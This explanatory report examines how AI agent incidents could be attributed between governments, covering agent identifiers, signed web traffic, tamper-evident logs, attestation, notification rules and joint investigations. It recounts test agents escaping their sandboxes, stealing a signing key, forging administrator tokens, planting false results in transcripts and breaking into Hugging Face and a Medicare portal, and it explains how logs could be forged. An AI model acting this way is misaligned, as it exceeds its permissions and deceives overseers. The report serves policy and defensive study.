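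The amount of damage may partly explain the difference. RAND's scenario had 26 deaths and attacks on power and water systems, whereas most computer intrusions steal data or interrupt services. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that events on the ground, not the use of AI alone, will continue to determine when conflicts escalate. If so, officials would probably respond calmly to another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, even if they suspected a state. Staying calm would be much harder after a failure that killed people. The think tank also warns that the speed and opacity of AI systems make misperception more likely.

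The record of restraint may be less reassuring if AI incidents become very common. Suppose 300 serious cyber incidents between states had passed without military escalation. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the risk of escalation could still be as high as about 1 per cent per incident. If AI agents then caused 1,000 comparable incidents with the same risk, as many as ten might escalate. The number could also be zero, because a record with no escalations sets only an upper limit on the risk.

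The risk could change as officials see more AI incidents. Many harmless accidents might make them slower to suspect an attack, or a series of unexplained incidents might look to them like a campaign of attacks. Much of the discussion on this subject is speculative, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of "a great deal of hype" about how military AI might transform deterrence and stability between rival powers.

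The speed of automated responses is a more specific reason to doubt that past restraint will continue. Governments had months or years to decide what to do about NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if several states adopted policies of automatic retaliation, a false alarm could turn into a war before humans intervened. It cites a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. The leak suggested that the system might later be able to strike back without human involvement.

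That was a possible future use, and the example does not show that the agency gave the system this power. Even when an agent acts quickly, a government does not have to retaliate quickly, and officials can disconnect a machine while they investigate. Past restraint is a better guide to the future if governments limit automatic defences to measures such as disconnection and leave retaliation to people.

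## Technical records that would show what an agent did and who ran it

If officials disconnect a machine and delay retaliation, investigators gain time, but that time is useful only if someone has kept the right records. In July 2026, Hugging Face had detailed logs of the damage but did not know who was running the agents that caused it. OpenAI, which was running them, had records of their test runs but did not know they had harmed anyone else.

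Engineers have proposed several kinds of record that could have linked an agent's actions to its operator sooner. Most would identify the software or its operator, but few would help show whether anyone ordered the harm, and none could prove on its own that a state did.

### Agent identifiers

An AI agent's identifier would work roughly like an aircraft's tail number. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving one to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, because two sessions with the same product can behave very differently. The identifier is a unique string that comes with further information, such as a list of earlier incidents. The agent would present its identifier whenever it dealt with a bank, a telephone company or a website.

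In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates several sub-agents to make scam calls, perhaps through different AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier, which links to the identifier of the agent that created it. Police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might find the user anyway by tracing IP addresses, so the identifiers may only save time.

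*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tying an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when investigators had good reason to ask, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal cases. Existing access tokens are a poor substitute because each works with a single service, so they cannot link one agent's actions against several victims. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that standards groups have mostly taken a similar approach, treating agents as temporary computing jobs that act for a person or organisation.

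A genuine identifier can establish which agent acted and often who ran it, but not what the operator wanted. An attacker could alter an identifier in transit, invent one in somebody else's name, or attach a real one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues warn that relying on unverifiable identifiers could lead to false accusations, and that investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive. A badly protected identifier would work well as a false flag because a forged one would name a culprit directly, rather than only hinting at one as the forged header in Olympic Destroyer did.

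Operators may also have commercial reasons to leave their agents unidentified, since websites can block agents they recognise. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works like a human assistant. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which describes this dispute, surveyed the public documentation of 30 agents. Only seven had published the stable browser labels and IP ranges that a website needs to recognise them. Six used labels resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so they looked like human visitors. The index did not test the agents, so their behaviour may differ from the documentation.

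### Signed web traffic

A browser label is easy to copy, and an IP address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. Web Bot Auth, a project at the body that writes the internet's technical standards, would replace both with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website.
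2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is contacting, the times at which the signature begins and ends, and the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the signed parts, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that somebody holding the private key signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". If the public key is on a well-known company's domain, a site can reasonably connect the request with that company. But anyone can register a new domain, sign requests from it for a day and then abandon it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity, so the signature does not prove that an AI model was involved.

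The minimum signature can also be misused because it covers neither the page nor the content of the request. Anyone who captures it can use it for other requests to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and lets signers cover more of the request. If someone steals the private key, the provider can remove the public key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies.

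Agents can steal signing keys. OpenAI reports that on 13 July its agents took the key that the Artifactory package server used to sign access tokens, then forged administrator tokens that the server accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the stolen key material in a cache and used it to forge administrator tokens too. The key signed login tokens rather than web requests, but a web-signing key within an agent's reach would be just as exposed.

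Few agents sign their requests so far. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent did. Google's *Changelog* records that some of its own automated visitors began signing theirs in May 2026, and Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that one agent signs some of its requests. Most web requests are still unsigned. Meunier and Major stress that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, so an investigator should not treat it as a sign of evasion.

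Wider adoption would still leave attackers free to opt out, for example by not signing their traffic. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) note in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that individuals can deploy automated attacks with very little infrastructure, while automated defence takes extensive integration and coordination. Signed traffic also depends on coordination, since it becomes useful only when many companies sign and many sites check.

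### Activity logs

An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs, including its instructions, the tools it uses and the results they return. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that a company running an agent for customers can see all of this by default, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. Cloud companies also have records of who rented a machine.

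An investigator can answer more questions with these logs together than with any other measure. An operator's log can show which agent acted, for which customer and on what instructions. The instructions are usually the best technical evidence of whether anyone ordered the harm. Staff messages and earlier alerts help establish whether the operator should have foreseen it.

Logs are less useful when several agents share a login. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same credential for Artifactory, so a log entry under that credential did not by itself show which run had made the request. The company removed the credential from new jobs after the server failed in early July, but by 9 July agents were obtaining anonymous tokens instead.

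Agents may also interfere with the record. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the METR and Redwood Research reviewers found false results in some transcripts. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. Either way, an operator would benefit from keeping a second log on a system the agents cannot reach.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 10 of its 30 agents offered detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only warned users who had reached a limit. Companies may keep fuller logs internally, so it is hard to say how much operators record.

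### A tamper-evident log in three entries

An operator that holds the only copy of a log can edit it after an incident. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the text gives an entirely different string. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new record:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

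Here H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of text end to end. The example below starts from *h*₀ = 0000 and uses invented four-character hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character hashes.

1. Entry 1 is "02:10, run 88 starts", and *h*₁ = H(0000 || entry 1) = 3f9a.
2. Entry 2 is "02:14, run 88 contacts Hugging Face", and *h*₂ = H(3f9a || entry 2) = b71c.
3. Entry 3 is "02:20, run 88 ends", and *h*₃ = H(b71c || entry 3) = 5e02.

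At 02:21 the operator sends the last hash, 5e02, to an outside auditor. Weeks later, someone at the company changes entry 2 to "02:14, run 88 downloads a software package". The auditor recalculates the second hash and gets 90d4 instead of b71c, which exposes the edit.

A more careful forger would also replace b71c with 90d4. But the third hash depends on the second, so it changes to c8a3. The forger can replace that too, which makes the whole log consistent, but its last hash no longer matches the 5e02 that the auditor has held since 02:21. The forger would need a false log that ends in the same hash. Trial and error would easily find one if hashes were only four characters long, but SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a match.

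The chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. If the logging program had not recorded the contact with Hugging Face, the log would contain only entries 1 and 3, the operator would send the auditor H(3f9a || entry 3), and every later check would succeed. The auditor could discover the gap only by comparing the log with an outside record, such as Hugging Face's record of a visit at 02:14.

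The chain also doesn't help if the operator rewrites the log before sending out any hash. Someone who changed entry 2 at 02:20 could recalculate the later hashes and send c8a3 to the auditor, who would then hold a valid hash of a false log. Sending a hash every minute instead of every day leaves less time for this, but an operator that planned the deception could write false entries from the start.

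### Retained reasoning

Operators can also save a model's written reasoning, which helps to distinguish an unintended intrusion from an ordered one, though not conclusively.

Since the July intrusion, OpenAI has been extending its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and it aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this already knowing what to look for, and its staff had let the tests continue after an alert in June.

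The company that runs an agent may not have a record of the agent's reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute's agent deceived the maintainers of a software project, the institute had only summaries of its reasoning from the model's developer. One company may therefore hold the instructions while another, possibly in a different country, holds the full reasoning.

### Signed models and component lists

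A developer can hash a model's parameter file and sign the hash. Anyone who receives the file can then check that it is the version the developer released. A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names the base model, libraries and sometimes the training data in a product, ideally with a hash for each. The developer who found Kimi K2.5 inside Cursor's Composer 2 had to intercept network traffic, which a published list would have made unnecessary.

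These records mainly identify software. They can also help distinguish a fault from an intervention, because a file that no longer matches its signature has changed since the developer signed it. Such a check would have been useful in OpenAI's sandboxes. From 9 July an agent tried to replace a trusted package of test software in Artifactory's cache with one that agents had prepared. The false package had the same name but different contents, and therefore a different hash. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it.

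A signature cannot show that a model was sound when the developer signed it. If somebody had poisoned the training data, the backdoored model would still carry a valid signature. Fine-tuning also changes the hash, so each company that modifies a model has to sign its own version and name the model it started from. If a company leaves out that name, investigators have to rely on statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. A list can also be wrong by accident, as Kuditipudi and colleagues found when they tested the documentation of a popular research model.

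The tools already exist, but their use is largely voluntary. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released software for signing models in 2025, and the two main formats for component lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe AI models.

### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a processor produces evidence of what it is running. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the hash of an approved version. If the hash covers the model and the agent software, the outsider can confirm which model the machine loaded without seeing the model's parameters.

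Attestation could also strengthen a hash chain by making it harder for an operator to leave out entries without being noticed. An auditor could inspect the logging program once, then use attestation to confirm that the operator was still running the same program.

Attestation is weaker against someone who takes over the machine later, because a measurement made at start-up does not cover what happens afterwards. In the July tests, agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox and later of an underlying server. Researchers with physical access to computers have also extracted attestation keys, and a government running its own data centre has that access. Such a government could also run an attack from some machines and present attestations only from others that were not involved. Investigators would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Chinese and American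 officials may be reluctant to trust a company from the other's country.

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support attestation, and Apple has used it since 2024 to let iPhones check the servers that handle some AI requests. Apple built its system to protect users' data, so it does not provide a history of what an agent did.

The table assumes that the records are genuine and that investigators can obtain them.

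| Measure | Fault or intervention? | Which software and machines? | Who operated them? | Did the operator order or foresee the harm? | Was a state behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | No | Which agent | Often | No | No |
| Signed web traffic | No | Only which key | If the key belongs to a known company | No | No |
| Activity logs | Often | Yes | Yes, with account records | Partly, from instructions and alerts | Rarely |
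| Retained reasoning | Partly | No | No | Partly | Rarely |
| Signed models and component lists | Only changes after signing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hardware attestation | Only changes before start-up | Yes | Rarely | No | No |

### What would have helped in July 2026

OpenAI's logs were the quickest way to identify the operator. The company later reconstructed many of its agents' requests to the minute, so much of the evidence already existed. If staff had been able to search every outbound connection by destination and test run, they could have checked for connections to Hugging Face as soon as it announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before the two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. Someone would still have had to suspect those agents before running the search.

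OpenAI provided a controlled web service for jobs that needed internet access, and in May its logs recorded agents using it to write to Hugging Face. In July the agents left the sandbox through Artifactory instead, so a signing system attached only to the approved service would not have signed their traffic.

If Artifactory had signed everything it sent out, Hugging Face might have found OpenAI's signature in its own logs. But OpenAI was a customer whose staff presumably sent many legitimate requests, so Hugging Face would still have had to connect the signed requests with the intrusion. The agents also sent traffic through the Modal customer's application, a public web-testing service and a website that takes screenshots of other pages, and requests from those systems would have carried no OpenAI signature.

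Each of the companies in between may have logged one step of the route. Investigators could have asked each company in turn for its logs, but that would have taken time, and they could not have traced the route past a company that kept none.

The agents were using other people's access tokens, so identifiers tied to user accounts would have named those people and could have done real harm. An identifier tied to the agent would have avoided this, but agents that ignored their permitted channels would have had no reason to attach one.

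Model signatures, component lists and attestation would not have helped Hugging Face find the operator. Hugging Face never had a copy of the prototype's parameters, and the malicious commands ran on its own servers and Modal's. After OpenAI came forward, attestation could have helped outsiders confirm which models OpenAI had been running.

### Are AI failures easier to trace than human hacking?

Human hackers plan in their heads and in private conversations, which investigators can seldom recover. Everything an AI agent reads or writes passes through computers, and whoever runs it can save all of it. An honest operator with these records can arguably reconstruct an AI failure in far more detail than investigators can usually reconstruct a human attack.

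OpenAI's investigation supports this. The company searched the reasoning and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that agents had first written a file to Artifactory at 07:59 UTC on 20 April, almost three months before the intrusion, and had misused Hugging Face tokens in May. Few investigators of human hackers have a comparable record of the suspects' earlier attempts and their reasoning at the time.

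But OpenAI had most of this evidence for weeks before anyone understood it. An internal team had noticed some of the message board activity in May. Full records made the July intrusion easier to explain once OpenAI knew it was responsible, but they did not lead the company to investigate.

The argument also depends on the operator being willing to share its logs. A victim cannot search them, and a rival government has little reason to trust a selection made by the operator. When someone runs the model themselves, as the BOSSAI attacker did, investigators may have to obtain files from that person's server.

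Tamper-evident records could make an operator's explanation more believable. As an invented example, suppose the probability of an attack is 50 per cent before the operator produces its logs, and an honest operator can produce a clean log in 95 per cent of accidents. If attackers can fake a clean log in 80 per cent of attacks, seeing one lowers the probability of an attack only to about 46 per cent. If outside auditors have been receiving hashes of the logs all along, so that attackers can fake one convincingly in only 20 per cent of attacks, the probability falls to about 17 per cent.

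AI failures may therefore be easier to explain than human hacking, but only for the operator. That advantage would matter little in a dispute between rival governments unless outsiders could check the records.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Detailed logs of agents also reveal a lot about the people who use them. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that if agents take over much of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Governments could abuse that information for surveillance, and data protection laws may limit what companies keep.

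Business customers often want AI providers to keep as little data as possible. Some providers offer contracts under which they do not log requests, and customers can sometimes delete logs. One such arrangement at Google kept data for 72 hours, according to *Visibility into AI Agents*. The last recorded action in the Hugging Face intrusion was on the afternoon of 13 July, so a log kept for 72 hours would have been gone by the afternoon of 16 July, four days before the companies matched their evidence. Keeping logs longer would help investigators, but it would also expose the data of many people who had done nothing wrong.

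A large store of logs is worth attacking because it can contain passwords, private documents and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Identifiers carry a similar risk, since an attacker who learned which agents handled large payments would know which to target.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Their logs may reveal unreleased models and test methods, and a competitor could use a model's full reasoning to train one of its own. A component list can reveal to rivals which suppliers a company depends on. Some of these objections are convenient for a company that doesn't want its failures examined, but a developer could reasonably refuse to give a foreign government its complete records.

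Operators can reduce these drawbacks by limiting who sees what. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that outsiders could receive summaries or records without names, and that investigators who need more could request specific entries and justify the request. An operator can reveal even less by sending an auditor only a hash of the log every minute. Each entry must include some random characters, or an outsider could guess a short entry and check the guess against the hash. After an incident, the operator would disclose only the relevant entries, and the auditor could confirm that nobody had changed them. A foreign government would still have to accept the auditor's word that the operator had not withheld other relevant entries.

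## Notifying other governments and investigating together

An operator's records do not help a foreign victim that is unaware of the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of it almost twelve weeks later, from an email to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

### The Medicare portal breach

During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run its commands without an account.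 The agent read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia, which runs the portal. It sent the email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, to an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

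Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details of the breach on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and said Altman did not mention the breach. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public at the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September. Albanese also complained to Altman about the delay, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

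The Medicare breach is a case of late notification, but nobody blamed the wrong party, and there is no public sign that anyone suspected a foreign state in the meantime. For the first 83 days, nobody in the Australian government appears to have known about the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the email. Once the email arrived, Services Australia had the operator's name. The messages show officials checking a software flaw and worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

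Services Australia would have had a much harder problem if it had found the intrusion on its own in July. OpenAI's agents had also been active on the websites of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department, where they used an exposed access key. An analyst who connected the three incidents could reasonably have suspected that an intelligence service was exploring Australian government systems.

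### What a suspicious government would need to hear

Australia had little reason to doubt an American company's explanation. A government that already suspects a rival would want more than a denial, because the rival would deny involvement whether it was innocent or guilty. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance the rival ordered the intrusion, and that innocent states deny involvement 99 per cent of the time and guilty ones 95 per cent. A denial would then lower the chance that the rival ordered it to 49 per cent.

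A claim of accident has the same weakness if it comes without evidence. In February 2023 China said that a balloon over the United States was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, later told CBS that the balloon had collected no intelligence over the country and that high winds had probably carried it there. If he was right, the Chinese explanation was partly true, but China had given American officials no evidence to help them tell which part.

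A useful notification would start with details the victim can check, such as times, network addresses, commands and the names of any files left behind. OpenAI's email met part of this standard. It described how the agent got in, mentioned a small test file the agent had created on the server, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Details that match the victim's own logs are good evidence that the sender has the operator's records.

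But a guilty operator would have the same details. To show that nobody ordered the break-in, the notification would also need to include the agent's instructions and the full record of the run, with some assurance that nobody had edited the record. The operator should say what it has done to stop the agent and which other organisations the agent reached, and let the victim's experts question its staff. If a foreign government also suspects a sponsor, it will want to know whether the company was working for its home country's military or intelligence services. Only the company's government can answer that with any authority, and even its answer would need supporting evidence from contracts or payments.

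Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to notify victims even with partial information. But partial information can turn out to be wrong. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, whereas OpenAI's later statement, as Gibson relays it, lists credentials among what the agent retrieved. Australia could treat this as an embarrassing correction, but a rival might well have taken it for a lie. The operator should therefore state in its first notice, sent within hours, which points it has confirmed and which it has not yet checked.

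The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They saw what might have been a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half, and there too the people who received messages were not the people who needed them. Governments also need a quick way to confirm who sent a warning, because anyone can write to a public inbox and claim to be OpenAI.

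### Who has to tell whom

Most cybersecurity laws require the attacked organisation to report the incident. The European Union's NIS2 directive, for example, gives important companies 24 hours to send an early warning after they become aware of a significant incident. But a victim can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Newer AI laws put the duty to report on the developer, who may be the only party that knows about the incident.

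The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns its model was involved. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it arguably does not cover an internal prototype, and Australia is outside the EU.

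California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents". In most cases the definition requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent reading files on a statistics server would probably not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but has a shorter reporting deadline.

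The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a political pledge that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The pledge comes closest to covering foreign victims, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

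| Rule or pledge | Who receives the report | Deadline | Duty to tell a foreign victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger | No |
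| New York's RAISE Act | The state government | 72 hours | No |
| Paris Call | Signatories share alerts | None | No, only a voluntary pledge |

Authorities that receive these reports may pass them on. For instance, California's emergency office can send them to the federal government, which could then warn an ally. But the laws don't require the federal government to warn allies, and a report that stayed with the California office would not have helped the Australian government.

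Australia is trying to close the gap from the victim's side. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the breach, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covers AI companies' notification duties and how warnings travel inside government. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations but has not published the findings. The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, although a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats it as settled. Legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a reporting duty.

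Two of the recommendations may work against each other. One would protect developers who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing rules that limit how Australian agencies can use what companies tell them. Another is to explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that fears prosecution may stay silent, particularly about an intrusion the victim has not noticed. The protection would therefore have to be clear enough for a lawyer to rely on within hours.

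National laws also add to the work. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and a company notifying that many could face dozens of different forms and deadlines. Australia's review mentions common international standards for incident reporting, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help develop ways for companies and governments to disclose such incidents. Even a shared form and a list of contacts who answer at any hour would have saved Australia at least the first five days after the email.

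The closest precedent for a duty to notify other governments comes from nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected the radiation two days later and at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others at once if an accident may affect them, and to give its time, place and likely cause.

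Its record is mixed. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source, and no state has acknowledged the release. A treaty on AI incidents would face a worse version of this problem, because AI agents leave no physical trace that neighbouring countries could measure.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

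*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposed several confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without giving up any weapons. One was an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), written after a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at Berkeley, gave a longer list that included crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and joint exercises.

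Hotlines have worked when both sides wanted to use them. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that Israel had fired in error and that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier passed the message to Egypt. After an AI failure, a government would likewise have to explain actions that the other side could see and might misread.

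Direct contact has been less useful in other cases. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador could not get Chinese officials to return his calls for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The United States and Russia set up a channel for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. The message got through, but Moscow went on denying any involvement, and the channel could not make either side believe the other.

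In an AI incident, a government may not know whether its own companies are responsible, a difficulty that none of these cases had. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going. On 17 July 2026, an American official could not have explained the Hugging Face intrusion to another government, even with a working hotline, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. A government should therefore be able to use a hotline to say that it does not know, that it has asked its companies to search their records, and when it will call again. This might give officials a reason to wait, though it would not clear anyone.

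Horowitz and Scharre modeled their incident agreement on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The two navies' warships and aircraft had been harassing one another and sometimes colliding. The agreement barred them from simulating attacks on each other's ships and required them to signal their movements clearly. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints without involving their foreign ministries. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and Lynn-Jones (1985) judged the agreement a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. But it did not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters Moscow claimed.

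Much of this would transfer to drones and unmanned ships, which armed forces own and their rivals can see. It fits software agents less well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to a private company, and no navy or ministry was directing them. The annual meeting may be the most useful part to copy. If technical staff from both countries reviewed the past year's accidents together, they would learn what an ordinary failure looks like and meet the people they would need to call in a crisis.

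### Joint investigation on the model of civil aviation

The Hugging Face case was solved when two companies compared their evidence. Civil aviation has rules for governments to do the same. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage and see the evidence. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The investigators should publish a preliminary account within about 30 days.

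For an AI incident, the victim's country would lead the inquiry, and the countries of the operator and the model's developer would send representatives. If a product had an American operator and a Chinese base model, experts from both countries would take part. Chinese experts would then see the evidence before anyone accused China, and the American side could question them about the model.

The shooting down of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 shows how badly such an inquiry is needed when a state has already decided that an accident was hostile. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Moscow insisted that the plane had been on a deliberate spying mission. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders within weeks, but the government kept this secret for nine years, withholding evidence that would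 have cleared the crew of spying. After Russia handed the recordings over, the International Civil Aviation Organization concluded in 1993 that the crew had not noticed that the autopilot was failing to follow the planned route.

The investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, went better but had clear limits. Ukraine delegated the safety inquiry to the Netherlands, and Russia took part through a representative, as did several other countries. After 15 months the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft. Its task did not include finding out who fired the missile, which fell to a separate criminal investigation by five countries. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in November 2022, more than eight years after the attack. Russia rejected the findings of both investigations.

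An inquiry on the aviation model would therefore be most useful for the early questions, such as whether an agent was involved, which one it was and what it did. It would be less suited to deciding whether someone gave an order, because a no-blame process has little authority to search a ministry. AI incidents also lack some of the conditions that make aviation inquiries work. Agents do not carry recorders built to a common standard, as airliners do, and OpenAI had deactivated the prototype behind most of the July intrusion before outside reviewers could test it. Governments would at least have to require companies to preserve the model, its instructions and its logs as soon as they learn of an incident.

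### An independent attribution body

When two governments distrust each other, a third party might be more convincing than either. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), proposed a consortium of technical experts and academics that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its conclusions. Governments would not be members, so that nobody could dismiss the findings as one state's propaganda. No such body with general authority over cyber incidents exists.

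Its main weakness would be limited access to evidence, because it would lack the intelligence sources used to attribute Olympic Destroyer and would depend on victims and operators to hand over logs.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is the nearest precedent. An earlier joint body with the United Nations had named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. The following year, the organisation's members voted to give it its own team to do this. In April 2020 the team attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. The Syrian and Russian governments rejected the report, but other governments had a detailed public case that did not depend on American or French intelligence alone.

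An attribution body for AI incidents might get more cooperation from the accused than the team in the Syrian case did. The accused in that case had every reason to obstruct the team, but a government falsely accused over an AI accident would want investigators to find the truth, and so would an honest operator. The body could therefore be better at clearing the innocent than at establishing guilt. It could not treat every refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, because innocent states also have secrets.

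### Proof that exposes secrets

Foreign experts who examined an operator's evidence could learn about its trade secrets and the weaknesses in its network. The victim would have to reveal which of its systems the agent reached and which flaws it used, and might not want a rival's experts to know. Intelligence services face the same problem when they hold the best evidence. After the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, the FBI blamed North Korea but said it could not publish everything it knew without endangering its sources and methods. As a result, many security specialists doubted the accusation for weeks.

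Governments sometimes decide that sharing evidence is worth revealing how they collected it. Five days after the loss of Flight 007, the American ambassador played intercepted recordings of the Soviet pilot to the UN Security Council. This revealed to Moscow that others were listening to its air defence radio. The recordings proved that a Soviet fighter had shot the airliner down, but not why the airliner was off course.

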